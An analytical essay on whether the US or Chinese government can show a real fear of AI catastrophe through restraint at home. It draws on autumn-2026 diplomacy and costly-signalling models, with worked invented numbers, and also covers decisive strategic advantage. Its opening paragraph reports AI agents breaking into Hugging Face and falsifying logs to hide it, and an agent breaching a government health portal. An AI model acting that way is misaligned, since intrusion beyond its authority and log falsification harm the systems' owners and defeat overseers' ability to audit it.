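# Can a government prove that it fears AI catastrophe by restraining itself at home?

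## Why a government's stated fear of AI is hard to believe

Some researchers, company executives and officials warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control or cause large-scale harm. They worry partly about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers and networks with little supervision. In 2026, nearly 700 agents built with models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to VOA, Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

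The United States and China lead the world in AI, and both governments now give some version of the warning that advanced AI could escape control or cause mass harm. Such a warning is a professed fear, whether or not the government giving it believes it. It usually comes with a request to slow down, accept a rule or share information. The government receiving it then has to work out whether the other is afraid or simply wants to win.

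A government that fears AI catastrophe might try to prove it by self-binding, which means limiting or burdening its own AI development. It could regulate its own companies, fund safety institutes, write limits into law or pause alone. People tend to trust a warning more when the person giving it has already made sacrifices to act on it, but it is much less clear whether self-binding would persuade a rival state in a technological race.

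### What Washington and Beijing said in autumn 2026

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese leader Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. On 24 September he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while President Donald Trump resisted curbs, The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump said that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China wanted this too, according to a Bloomberg report repeated in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

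The visit still produced an agreement. The White House announced a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. China's State Council confirmed both a day later in nearly the same words (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). On 28 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Beijing was ready to keep talking and presented the AI dialogue as part of a stable relationship between the two countries (Xinhua, 2026, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*).

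Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to run an incident channel, each government would first need a system requiring its own major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The sentences announcing the channel don't include a reporting requirement for companies.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said in New York on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days later, China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险*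 (2026) accused Washington of urging cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to China's state news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told the assembled leaders that "we have to be careful" with a technology he called "almost completely good". He then said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, 2026).

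He shifted a little afterwards. At the White House on 20 November, he said that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not at the cost of "trillions of dollars of value". He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), published in The Epoch Times, collects these remarks. The one about trillions is unusually useful because in it a head of government roughly states the limit of what he would pay for safety.

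Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. No written statement from the talks contains this understanding, as VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. The article also cites a precedent from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

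The United States and China scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, with Vice-Premier He Lifeng leading for China, UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, offered a broader assurance that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China", though it did insist on a favorable balance of power in the region, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two presidents were due to meet in Miami in mid-December, for the fourth time that year.

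Nothing in this record, as far as the two governments have explained it, requires either of them to slow, license or inspect any AI project at home.

### Why a state would want its rival to believe it

The most direct reason for a government to want a rival to believe its fear is that this belief makes mutual restraint easier. When two states consider slowing down together, each worries that the other will cheat, because a secret advance could bring a decisive lead. Cheating is less attractive to a state that truly believes its own programme might end in catastrophe. A rival that recognises this fear has less reason to expect cheating and can accept a deal with weaker inspection.

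A state may also want to calm its rival even when it isn't seeking a deal. Analysts call this reassurance, which means signalling that one is not a threat, and distinguish it from signalling resolve to fight. A government that sees its rival building data centres may assume a bid for dominance and hurry its own work. It has less reason to rush if it thinks the rival is proceeding with care. Colby's remark was a plain example of reassurance, and Bessent wanted the AI dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that dialogue could build confidence, although he thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

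Deterrence gives a further reason to doubt a government's stated fear. A state might threaten to sabotage or punish a rival's reckless AI project. Carrying out the threat would be dangerous, so the rival will take it seriously only if it thinks the state considers the project even more dangerous. Deterrence can also work without threats, when each side holds back because it fears losing control of its own systems and stays calm because it thinks the other side has the same fear. This fails as soon as one side concludes that the other is only pretending to be afraid.

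### Three possible speakers

Any of three quite different governments could tell a rival that advanced AI may escape human control.

A *fearful state* believes that its own AI programme, like its rival's, carries a serious risk of catastrophe. It would gladly slow down if its rival did, and might accept some loss to slow down alone.

An *ambitious state* thinks the risk of catastrophe is low and wants to lead in AI. It may claim to fear AI so that its rival slows down, which would let the ambitious state catch up if it is behind or stay ahead if it is leading.

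The remaining speaker fears only its rival's AI. It is easy to confuse with the fearful state because its alarm is sincere, but that alarm gives it a reason to develop AI faster. Bessent's public remarks in 2026 often fit this description. In June he said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to the headline of Seth (2026), *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In September he said that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*). On 20 November, while praising the understanding on military AI, he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A Chinese official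 could believe all of these remarks and still expect no American restraint.

American officials have the same reason to doubt China's stated fear. Bessent, Trump and McGuire all describe the United States as ahead, though McGuire places China close enough to believe it can catch up. A state in second place gains if the leader accepts limits. Xi's calls for human control would therefore serve China equally well whether it fears AI or just wants to catch up, and an American official cannot tell which is true from the calls alone.

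A real government may also contain more than one of these speakers. Frudd reported that on 30 September, seven weeks before Trump asked for care in Shenzhen, his secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. An observer in Beijing has to decide which man speaks for the state, and it is usually safer to assume that the one with the budget does.

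### What makes a signal informative

A rival discounts a government's professed fear because a government that wasn't afraid could easily say the same thing. Scholars of international politics propose a costly signal as the remedy, meaning an act that a state would be unwilling to take if it did not hold the belief it professes. A cook who eats from the pot before serving the guests sends such a signal. Eating does an honest cook almost no harm, but it would poison a cook who had tampered with the food. This difference persuades the guests much more than the absolute size of either harm.

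A brief on AI from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a slightly different definition. It counts a statement or action as costly if the sender would suffer political, reputational or financial harm by backing down. This definition suits promises and threats well, but it is incomplete as a test of hidden beliefs, because a state may keep a costly promise for reasons unrelated to fear.

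The political scientist James Fearon modelled two ways a state can back its word by accepting a loss. *Sinking costs* means taking a loss now that the state can't recover whatever it does later. A couple who put down a non-refundable deposit on a wedding hall have sunk a cost, because they can't get the money back whether or not they marry. *Tying hands* means arranging to take a loss later, but only if the state breaks its commitment. A smoker ties her hands if she gives a friend £500 that the friend will keep if she lights another cigarette and return if she doesn't.

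Governments often bind themselves through an *audience cost*, the political penalty a leader suffers for breaking a public commitment. Someone who tells the whole office he will run a marathon faces a small audience cost if he drops out. For a president, the penalty might be lost votes or a hostile legislature, and it depends on whether people at home notice the broken commitment and mind it.

CSET adds two further kinds of cost. *Installment costs* are paid over time, as when a state maintains a verification system or accounts for the chips in its data centres every year. *Reducible costs* are paid up front but can be earned back, as with investment in AI models that are easier to interpret. Reducible costs are weak proof of fear, because a state that expects its money back might spend it without being afraid.

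A signal *separates* when only one type of state sends it, and *pools* when both types do, so the observer learns nothing from it. Among used-car dealers, for example, the claim that a car runs beautifully pools because every dealer makes it. A five-year warranty separates because a dealer with bad cars would go broke honouring it.

Some invented numbers show how much hangs on this. Suppose that a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the speaker is a fearful state and a 70% chance that it is an ambitious one. If both types would certainly make the same speech, then after the speech the chance is still 30%. Now suppose that a fearful state would adopt some domestic measure with probability 90% and an ambitious state with probability 10%. On seeing the measure, the rival should revise the chance of fear to

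(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 79%.

If the ambitious state would adopt the measure with probability 80%, perhaps because it brings other benefits, the same calculation gives only about 33%. The government may have given up just as much in both cases.

When a government doesn't restrain itself at home, its fear of AI catastrophe is harder to judge than when it does. It may be unafraid, or it may be afraid but unwilling to risk the exploitation loss, which is what a restrained state loses if its rival keeps racing.

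### Four kinds of domestic measure

Four families of measure could carry a signal of this kind:

- **Safety spending** pays for institutes, staff and facilities that test AI systems. CSET counts large investments in testing infrastructure among sunk costs.
- **Regulation of domestic companies** includes licensing, registration and the incident reports that Triolo thinks the new channel would need.
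- **Statutory limits** are prohibitions or ceilings that a legislature writes into law. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for one in November when she urged Congress to ban artificial superintelligence.
- **Unilateral pauses**, or unilateral moratoria, stop some or all advanced development on one side without an agreement. Ansari wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development as well.

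An assessment of whether a restraint shows real fear can start with what the government gives up and who bears the burden. A testing institute draws on the public budget. A licensing rule mainly burdens companies, which may complain loudly enough for other countries to notice, or may lobby until little of the burden remains. A pause gives up time in the AI race, which an ambitious state values more than money.

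Governments restrain AI for many reasons. American state lawmakers are restricting data centres at a record pace because communities object to electricity costs, water use and noise, according to ChinaTechNews.com's article on Bessent. The Daily Jagran reports that China has strict content and algorithm rules alongside its censorship requirements. Measures like these can impose real costs on AI developers, but they are almost no evidence that a government fears losing control of AI, because a government without that fear has reason enough to adopt them.

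Finally, a rival will ask how the state could undo the measure and whether outsiders would notice. CSET classifies licensing requirements as sunk costs, but a government can avoid their future costs by repealing them. A legislature can repeal a statute too, but usually in public and after a vote. A pause may be the most expensive of the four measures on the day it starts, but it may also be among the quickest to reverse, because the chips, data centres and engineers are all still there.

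## Signalling theory: which costs separate a fearful state from an ambitious one

Political scientists developed the theory of costly signals mainly to explain threats of war, in which a state tries to convince its rival that it will fight. Much of the theory also applies to a government trying to convince its rival that it fears AI and would rather hold back, but a measure that would prove a willingness to fight can be useless as proof of fear.

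### Fearon's two games

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, analysed two small games, one for sinking costs and one for tying hands. Both have a defender, which holds something of value such as a territory, and a challenger, which might try to take it. Only the defender knows its own resolve, meaning whether it would really fight. Play goes in three steps:

1. The defender chooses a signal, which can be large, small or nothing at all.
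2. The challenger sees the signal and decides whether to challenge.
3. If the challenger does challenge, the defender either fights or backs down.

A defender that sinks costs incurs them at the first step, whether or not it later fights, so they can't affect its choice at the third. Tying hands instead creates a penalty that the defender suffers only if the challenger challenges and the defender then backs down. The threat of that penalty makes fighting more attractive at the third step.

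Fearon's first result is that leaders never bluff in equilibrium, a situation in which neither player could do better by changing its plan. A defender that has sent a costly signal of either kind will respond if challenged. Yoder (2026) explains the reasoning for tied hands in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. A defender that intends to fight never expects to incur the penalty for backing down, so it can make the penalty enormous, and a small penalty then looks like weakness. To seem determined, a bluffer would have to accept the enormous penalty too, and it would suffer badly if the challenger called its bluff. Fearon recognised that this logic doesn't seem to hold in every real case, and he left the discrepancy as a puzzle.

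His second result is that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war. A leader with tied hands loses nothing if the threat succeeds, but will find it harder to back away from a fight if it fails.

*National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes (Slantchev 2014), illustrates both mechanisms with numbers. Here the challenger sends the signal instead of the defender, and the signal's size is fixed. Each side gets 0 if nothing happens, 10 if the other side gives in and −10 if it gives in itself. The challenger may be tough or weak, and it signals by escalating, for example by putting its forces on alert. Escalating lowers a tough challenger's payoff by 5 and a weak one's by 11. Even if the defender gave in at once, a weak challenger would end up with −1, so it does not escalate. A tough challenger would end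 up with 5. A defender that sees escalation therefore knows that it faces a tough opponent and gives in, and there is no war.

If escalation costs the weak challenger only 7, winning would leave it with 3, so bluffing becomes worthwhile when the defender is likely enough to give in. The signal then no longer separates the two types, but it can still be useful to both sides. If the defender initially puts the chance that its opponent is tough below 80%, it resists 15% of the time, compared with 50% when escalation is free, and the risk of war falls by about two-thirds.

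Slantchev then removes the cost of escalating and gives the challenger an audience cost of 6, which lowers the value of backing down from −10 to −16. War with a weak defender is worth −12 to a weak challenger, so it would have backed down before but now prefers to fight. Its promise has changed what it will do, which a sunk cost could not have done. Tying hands in this way can also make war more likely.

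Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes Fearon's distinction as one between commitment and signalling. Tying hands commits a state to future behaviour, while sinking costs reveals what the state already wants. A rival watching a government restrict its own AI companies would want to know both whether the government is afraid today and whether the restrictions will still be there next year.

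Tying hands carries a different danger in an AI pause than in Fearon's game, because a government that makes its pause very hard to break may get stuck in it while its rival races ahead. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, doubts that states accept this sort of risk. The economist Thomas Schelling popularised the idea that Cold War governments made threats believable by removing their freedom to back out. Reiter argues that they mostly kept that freedom, because they feared that a binding promise would drag them into the wrong war. If he is right, even a fearful government will probably want a way out of its pause. In that case, a rival shouldn't treat the way out as proof of bad faith, although it does make the pause easier to fake.

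### Costs that overlap and costs that come later

Few real measures fit neatly into just one of Fearon's games. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2004) showed this with military mobilisation, which Fearon had used as an example of sinking costs. Calling up troops does sink costs, because the state can't get the money back. It also ties the state's hands, because it improves the chances of winning and so makes fighting more attractive compared with backing down.

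Slantchev studied the combination with a model in which one state holds a territory and another may want it. The holder first decides how many forces to mobilise. The other state, whose interest in the territory is private, can then mobilise too. The holder may then give up, attack or wait, and if it waits, the other state chooses between attacking and backing down. Each side's chance of victory and willingness to fight depend on the forces both have mobilised. If the other state has little interest in the territory, it doesn't mobilise. If its interest is moderate, it mobilises and attacks. If its interest is very strong, it mobilises so heavily that the holder gives up without a war.

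Half-measures are the most dangerous choice in this model because they commit a state to fight without persuading its opponent to give way. A partial AI pause might similarly slow a government's AI development enough to hurt it and still leave its rival unconvinced.

Some AI measures would also both sink costs and tie hands. A government that dismantled a large computing cluster would lose the money it had spent on it and would need time to rebuild before it could race again. Leaving the cluster idle would also waste money, but the government could switch it back on in an afternoon. Dismantling it is much better evidence of lasting restraint, even if the two measures cost the same in the first year.

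*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) organises these distinctions by whether the state incurs the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the state does afterwards. Together these give four kinds of cost, including the installment and reducible costs that CSET applies to AI. The military examples below follow the literature, and the AI examples are hypothetical.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | Military example | AI example |
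|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building a nuclear base in an ally's territory | Building a laboratory to test models |
| Installment | Later | No | Running the base | Running the laboratory every year |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, the state recovers some of it by keeping its word | Building bomb shelters before a threatened war | Leaving a deposit that a third party returns if the pause holds |
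| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the state pays only if it breaks its word | Publicly vowing to defend an ally | Publicly vowing not to train larger models |

Quek points out that a state can stop paying some installment costs. Others are unavoidable, for instance when the state has built something that it can't take down quickly. Ten years of promised funding for a safety institute is an avoidable cost, so a rival should count only the years of funding that it expects to see, unless something else ties the government's hands. Quek also tested in experiments whether ordinary people find the four kinds of cost convincing, but a cost can persuade an audience without separating fearful states from ambitious ones.

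### What changes when a state signals fear

In all these games a state tries to look dangerous. A state that says it fears AI is usually trying to reassure others, which Yoder argues is harder.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd has modelled reassurance as a problem of trust. Some states prefer mutual cooperation to taking advantage of a cooperative partner, and others prefer to take advantage. Neither side knows which sort of state it faces. They might begin with a modest step, such as a trade treaty, and move on to a security treaty if the first goes well. The opening step can reassure only if it gives up enough to deter a state that is waiting to exploit its partner, but little enough that a trustworthy state will risk being let down. If no step meets both conditions, the trustworthy state can't distinguish itself from an exploitative one.

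The same two conditions apply to fear. Yoder gives three reasons they are hard to meet in reassurance generally, and each has a counterpart in AI.

Honest reassurance usually hurts the honest state. A state that buys weapons to show resolve can use them if it has to fight, but a state that gives up weapons to show goodwill becomes more vulnerable, possibly to third countries as well as to the rival it hopes to reassure. AI restraint is like giving up weapons, so even a government that dreads its own AI programme may refuse to pause if it thinks a rival or some third country will take the lead. Gestures that require less sacrifice are easier to imitate. Yoder gives the example of purely defensive weapons. Where these are also the most efficient, a peaceful state can buy them without sacrificing anything, but so can most hostile ones. Safety research that makes AI products more reliable has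 the same drawback.

Cooperation is also harder to interpret when power is shifting. A rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, because open hostility might provoke others to contain it. Its good behaviour today is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave when it is strong. Yoder gives the example of China's cooperation with American-led institutions in the early 2000s, which could have come from shared goals or from a wish to keep growing undisturbed. A government whose AI programme is catching up has a similar reason to sound cautious.

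Finally, a rival may not know which issue motivated an act. Yoder notes that states seeking to reassure have an incentive to misrepresent their motives, whereas states making threats usually want others to know exactly what they care about. A government that restricted its AI companies for unrelated reasons can later present the restrictions as proof that it fears losing control of AI.

Fear also differs from ordinary goodwill because it is partly a belief about AI. Unlike resolve, which depends on how much a government wants something, fear depends on evidence, so an outsider can argue that it is mistaken. It could fade after a successful safety test or grow after an accident. A rival convinced that the fear is real may ask whether it is justified, and whether the other government has seen something alarming in its own laboratories.

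A government that thinks its AI programme might kill its citizens loses less by giving up part of the programme than a government that expects only profit and power from it. Spending a given sum, however, costs both governments the same. Restraint that reaches the AI programme itself therefore has a chance of separating the two types where spending may not.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. They illustrate the logic and don't estimate the real stakes.

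Let r be the depth of a state's restraint, where 0 means no restraint and 1 means a full pause for an agreed term. Restraint costs the state

r × (V + W − pL).

V is the gain the state gives up by not developing AI, here 100. W is the exploitation loss, here 150. L is the loss from a catastrophe, here 1,000, and p is the state's own estimate of the chance that its programme would cause one. Restraint avoids some of that danger, so pL is subtracted from what the state loses by restraining itself.

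A fearful state with p = 0.2 loses r × (100 + 150 − 200), or 50r, while an ambitious state with p = 0.01 loses r × (100 + 150 − 10), or 240r. The difference comes entirely from their beliefs about their own AI, since falling behind would hurt both equally.

Each state also gains if its rival believes it and slows down. Suppose being believed is worth 60 to the fearful state and 120 to the ambitious one, because the ambitious state would use the rival's slowdown to get ahead.

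The fearful state cannot prove itself by spending money. Only a payment above 120 would separate it from the ambitious state, which would pay anything less. Being believed is worth only 60 to the fearful state, so it would not pay that much.

The result is different for restraint. At r = 0.6, the fearful state would lose 30 and gain 60, so it would restrain itself. The ambitious state would lose 144 and gain 120, so it would not. The dividing line is r = 0.5, where the ambitious state's loss equals its gain of 120. Any deeper restraint separates the types, up to a full pause, under which the fearful state would lose 50 and the ambitious state 240. Below r = 0.5, both types would adopt the restraint, so the rival would learn nothing.

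In the example so far, a state that starts a pause finishes it. Suppose instead that it can drop a full pause after a quarter of the term, and that the rival has already responded by then. The ambitious state now loses a quarter of 240, or 60, and still gains 120, so it again benefits from faking.

A penalty for breaking the pause can fix this. If the penalty is above 60, the total cost of faking rises above 120 and the ambitious state stays out. The fearful state is also tempted to quit early, because the last three-quarters of the pause would cost it 37.5, but the same penalty keeps it in. In this example, a deep pause reveals the state's belief only if the state's hands are tied, so that it can't leave without a large penalty. Evidence, rather than arithmetic, is needed to show whether voters or legislators would really impose one.

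The test gives an awkward result for a state that fears only its rival's AI. Its estimate of danger from its own programme is low, say p = 0.01, so restraint costs it at least 240r, which is what restraint costs the ambitious state. If it expects a racing rival to cause a disaster, its exploitation loss might be 300 instead of 150, which would raise the cost to 390r. It will refuse a full pause unless being believed is worth more than 390 to it.

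Restraint at home can reveal only a government's fear of its own AI. A government like the one in Bessent's remarks could sincerely fear AI built by others, and the test would still group it with the ambitious state every time.

A state might send no signal for reasons other than the exploitation loss. In Slantchev's model of feigned weakness, a strong state may hide its strength during a crisis so that its opponent will underestimate it if war comes. A fearful state could stay silent for a different reason, which is that a rival that knows how frightened it is may demand more in return for slowing down.

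### How the result depends on the numbers

Modest changes are enough to break the example. The table changes one assumption at a time. "Fearful state accepts" is the deepest restraint that is worthwhile for the fearful state, and "ambitious state refuses" is the depth beyond which faking fear is not worthwhile for the ambitious state.

| Assumption | Fearful state accepts | Ambitious state refuses | Does any restraint separate them? |
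|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | Any depth | Above 0.50 | Yes |
| Exploitation loss W is 300 | Up to 0.30 | Above 0.31 | No |
| Fearful state's p is 0.1 | Up to 0.40 | Above 0.50 | No |
| Ambitious state's p is 0.05 | Any depth | Above 0.60 | Yes |
| Catastrophe loss L is 500 | Up to 0.40 | Above 0.49 | No |
| Being believed is worth 250 to the ambitious state | Any depth | Never | No |

With the other values unchanged, restraint separates the fearful state from the ambitious one only if the fearful state puts the risk from its own programme above 13%. At 25% or more, it would pause even if that persuaded no one, because the pause would leave it better off anyway. Between those figures, it would pause only to persuade others, and the pause can persuade them. A government that thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe might reasonably call itself afraid, but it couldn't prove its fear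 through this kind of restraint.

A larger exploitation loss also makes restraint worse for both types by the same amount, but the fearful state gives up restraint sooner because it has less to gain from being believed. Once W reaches 290, no depth of restraint separates the two types. How much a restrained state would lose in practice depends on how AI races unfold, and models of such races give conflicting results.

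The values of 60 and 120 are the easiest to dispute. A fearful state by definition worries about its rival's AI as well as its own, so it might place a very high value on the protection from catastrophe it gets if the rival slows down. An ambitious state may still gain more from being believed, because it can exploit the slowdown. But if being believed is worth 120 to the fearful state and 60 to the ambitious one, any payment between 60 and 120 separates them, and safety spending would be a good signal. The case against safety spending as a signal therefore depends on a claim about which state benefits more from a rival's slowdown, and nobody can learn that from a government's budget.

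The example also makes signalling easier than it would be in practice, because it assumes that the rival knows all the values and has to work out only which type of state it faces. A real observer would have to guess at V, W and L too. If it underestimated how much an ambitious state would lose by pausing, it would dismiss a signal that should have convinced it.

### When one state could win outright

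The stakes could be far larger than in the example. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a United States that might gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, enough power to get its way on everything that matters indefinitely. They think such an advantage may not be possible, but they worry that rivals might believe it is and attack first. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use the advantage to threaten their survival.

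This question is about abuse of power, which is separate from fear of AI. A peaceful government could think that AI is safe, and a government terrified of AI could still intend to dominate its rivals if it gained control of the technology. Patell and Guest also set aside proposals to refrain from building superintelligence, which they treat as a different strategy. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover a pause, but their reasoning about costs applies to much of what a fearful state might try.

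This model reverses Fearon's game. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal, and State B then decides whether to start a preventive war. If B does not attack, A acquires the decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Sunk costs fail in this game for nearly the same reason that money fails in the worked example. Suppose war would cost A 50, and dominance is worth 500 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained A would pay up to 50 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would pay up to 550, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance to dominate. Any payment large enough to deter an aggressive A would therefore also deter a restrained one. Installment costs also fail, because A must pay them whether or not it exploits its advantage.

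In Patell and Guest's game, the aggressive state always gains more from being trusted, because it alone wants to dominate. When the other state is fearful, either state could gain more, since a frightened state may badly want its rival to slow down. Their proof against sunk costs therefore doesn't automatically apply to a safety institute's budget, but it does apply if the ambitious state values a rival's slowdown more than the fearful state does, as the worked example assumed.

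Tied hands don't separate the types in the basic game either, because an aggressive A prefers making the promise to fighting a war. But even an aggressive A will keep the promise if the penalty for breaking it is larger than the gains from dominance, so B is safe without learning what A wanted. The types separate only under special conditions, for example if an aggressive A would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused.

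An AI pause could reassure a rival in the same way. If a government couldn't break the pause without ruinous consequences, the rival might not care whether the government had paused out of fear, ambition or domestic politics. The pause would then reassure the rival without proving that the government feared AI catastrophe. That may be enough for a rival that worries about cheating, but not for one that wants to predict what the government will do when the pause ends.

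The trouble is making the penalty large enough, and Patell and Guest describe two obstacles.

Patell and Guest describe a *power-shift problem*. A penalty that looks severe today may look trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. Foreign governments might no longer be able to punish it, and its own voters might not mind a broken promise that had benefited them. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs more promising because these put something concrete at risk. The United States could, for instance, keep many of its AI chips in a country outside its control and use them remotely. If it broke its word, the host could seize or destroy them. But the chips might be worth little compared with dominance, and a state with overwhelming power might take them back by force.

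The other obstacle is the *type-shift problem*. Signalling games usually assume that a state's type stays fixed, but real governments change leaders, and leaders change their minds, particularly when great power comes within reach. Patell and Guest show that even a small risk of such a change can undo a promise. Suppose that B regards domination by A as ten times as bad as a preventive war. Even if B is certain of A's good intentions today, it will prefer to attack if it sees more than a 10% chance that a restrained A will turn aggressive before A gains the advantage.

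Patell and Guest still see some hope for reassurance. Rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that it would abuse one. If so, a modest increase in trust could be enough to prevent a war. They suggest combining several imperfect measures, such as regular diplomacy and stronger congressional control over the use of force. Similarly, when a rival may partly believe a government's professed fear, a measure may help even if an ambitious state could sometimes copy it, as with the cheaper signal in Slantchev's lecture notes.

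Still, both problems make a believable pause harder to achieve. In the worked example, a penalty just above 60 for breaking the full pause was enough to keep an ambitious state from faking. But if better technology raises the value of developing AI from 100 to 200 a quarter of the way through the pause, the fearful state would lose 112.5 by completing the remaining three-quarters. That is more than the penalty, so it will break its promise even though it is as frightened as before.

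An election could do the same. If a new government puts the risk at 1% instead of 20%, finishing the pause will cost it 180 at the original values, so it will pay the penalty and start building, even though the old government was telling the truth and its pause passed the test when it began. To trust the pause through a change of government, the rival would need to see a penalty above 180, three times the penalty needed to deter a state that was faking fear.

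## Models and live cases of restraint that a rival can exploit

A pause can convince a rival because it gives up progress that an ambitious state would want to keep. It is also convincing because it leaves the state vulnerable, since a rival that keeps developing AI can use that time to catch up or take the lead.

Making a pause safer therefore tends to make it less convincing. For example, a government could wait until its lead was too long for anyone to catch up during the pause, but an ambitious government with the same lead could pause just as safely.

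Being believed can also hurt a frightened government, because the rival may demand concessions before it slows down. In the worked example, the fearful state lost 50 from a full pause and gained 60 from being believed, a net gain of 10. Suppose the rival believes the signal but wants better chips before it will slow down. If handing over the chips sets the fearful state back by more than 10, it would have done better not to signal. The rival also has little reason to limit its demand to 10, because once the state has lost the 50, it would still rather concede anything up to 60 than get no slowdown.

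### When restraint survives in models of a race

Whether a rival would exploit a pause depends on what it would gain by continuing to race, which researchers have tried to work out with several formal models.

*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a race between a leader and a laggard. Research produces discoveries at unpredictable times, and each side builds up a stock of knowledge. Some new technologies turn out to harm both sides. Whoever first reaches "transformative AI" gains a large advantage, and the other side suffers a loss. In the basic version, each side can see everything the other does.

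In this model, restraint is possible as a trade in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Stafford and Trager compare this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounced nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. Money works less well because a laggard that receives a single large payment can take it and carry on racing. If the leader pays in installments instead, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead to catch, and a laggard that foresees this won't agree to the deal. Shared knowledge, by contrast, keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to race again.

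The effect of the gap between leader and laggard depends partly on the value of small, near-term advances in AI. If they bring little benefit, the leader can persuade the laggard not to compete, as long as the laggard is far enough behind. If they are valuable and the prize for finishing first is also large, a deal is possible only when the laggard is close enough to force the leader into it. AI companies already earn a lot from each new model, so the United States and China are probably nearer to the second situation. If so, a long American lead would make a deal less likely, because Washington would see little need for one.

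In the basic model, both sides hold back because each can punish the other for cheating, and neither is trying to work out whether the other is afraid. An observer therefore couldn't treat their restraint as proof of fear.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn are more optimistic about what one side can achieve by slowing down. They modelled firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. The first to succeed wins an enormous prize, but an unsafe system could cause a catastrophe that hurts everyone. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed. Firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because they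 would suffer a catastrophe whether or not they took part.

But if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, because those hurrying mainly to avoid being beaten have less need to hurry. The cautious firm's motive doesn't matter, just as a government's motive for a pause doesn't matter if breaking the pause would do it too much harm. However, this result assumes that the commitment is credible, which a government would struggle to achieve, and that all the firms recognise the danger. A rival government that thought AI was safe could use the other's restraint to gain a head start.

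The outcome also depends on what each side can observe. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms profit from their own advances and lose profits when rivals advance, while progress at the frontier exposes them all to the same risk of disaster. When that risk is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if the others do. If firms can't observe one another perfectly, the result is a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the others will give up first.

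*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, deciding whether to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In the model, a mutual pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage and when neither state is sure that superintelligence is possible. Confidence that it can be built makes the laggard desperate and the frontrunner sure of itself. A government that tries to prove its fear by insisting that superintelligence is close could therefore make a rival keener to race.

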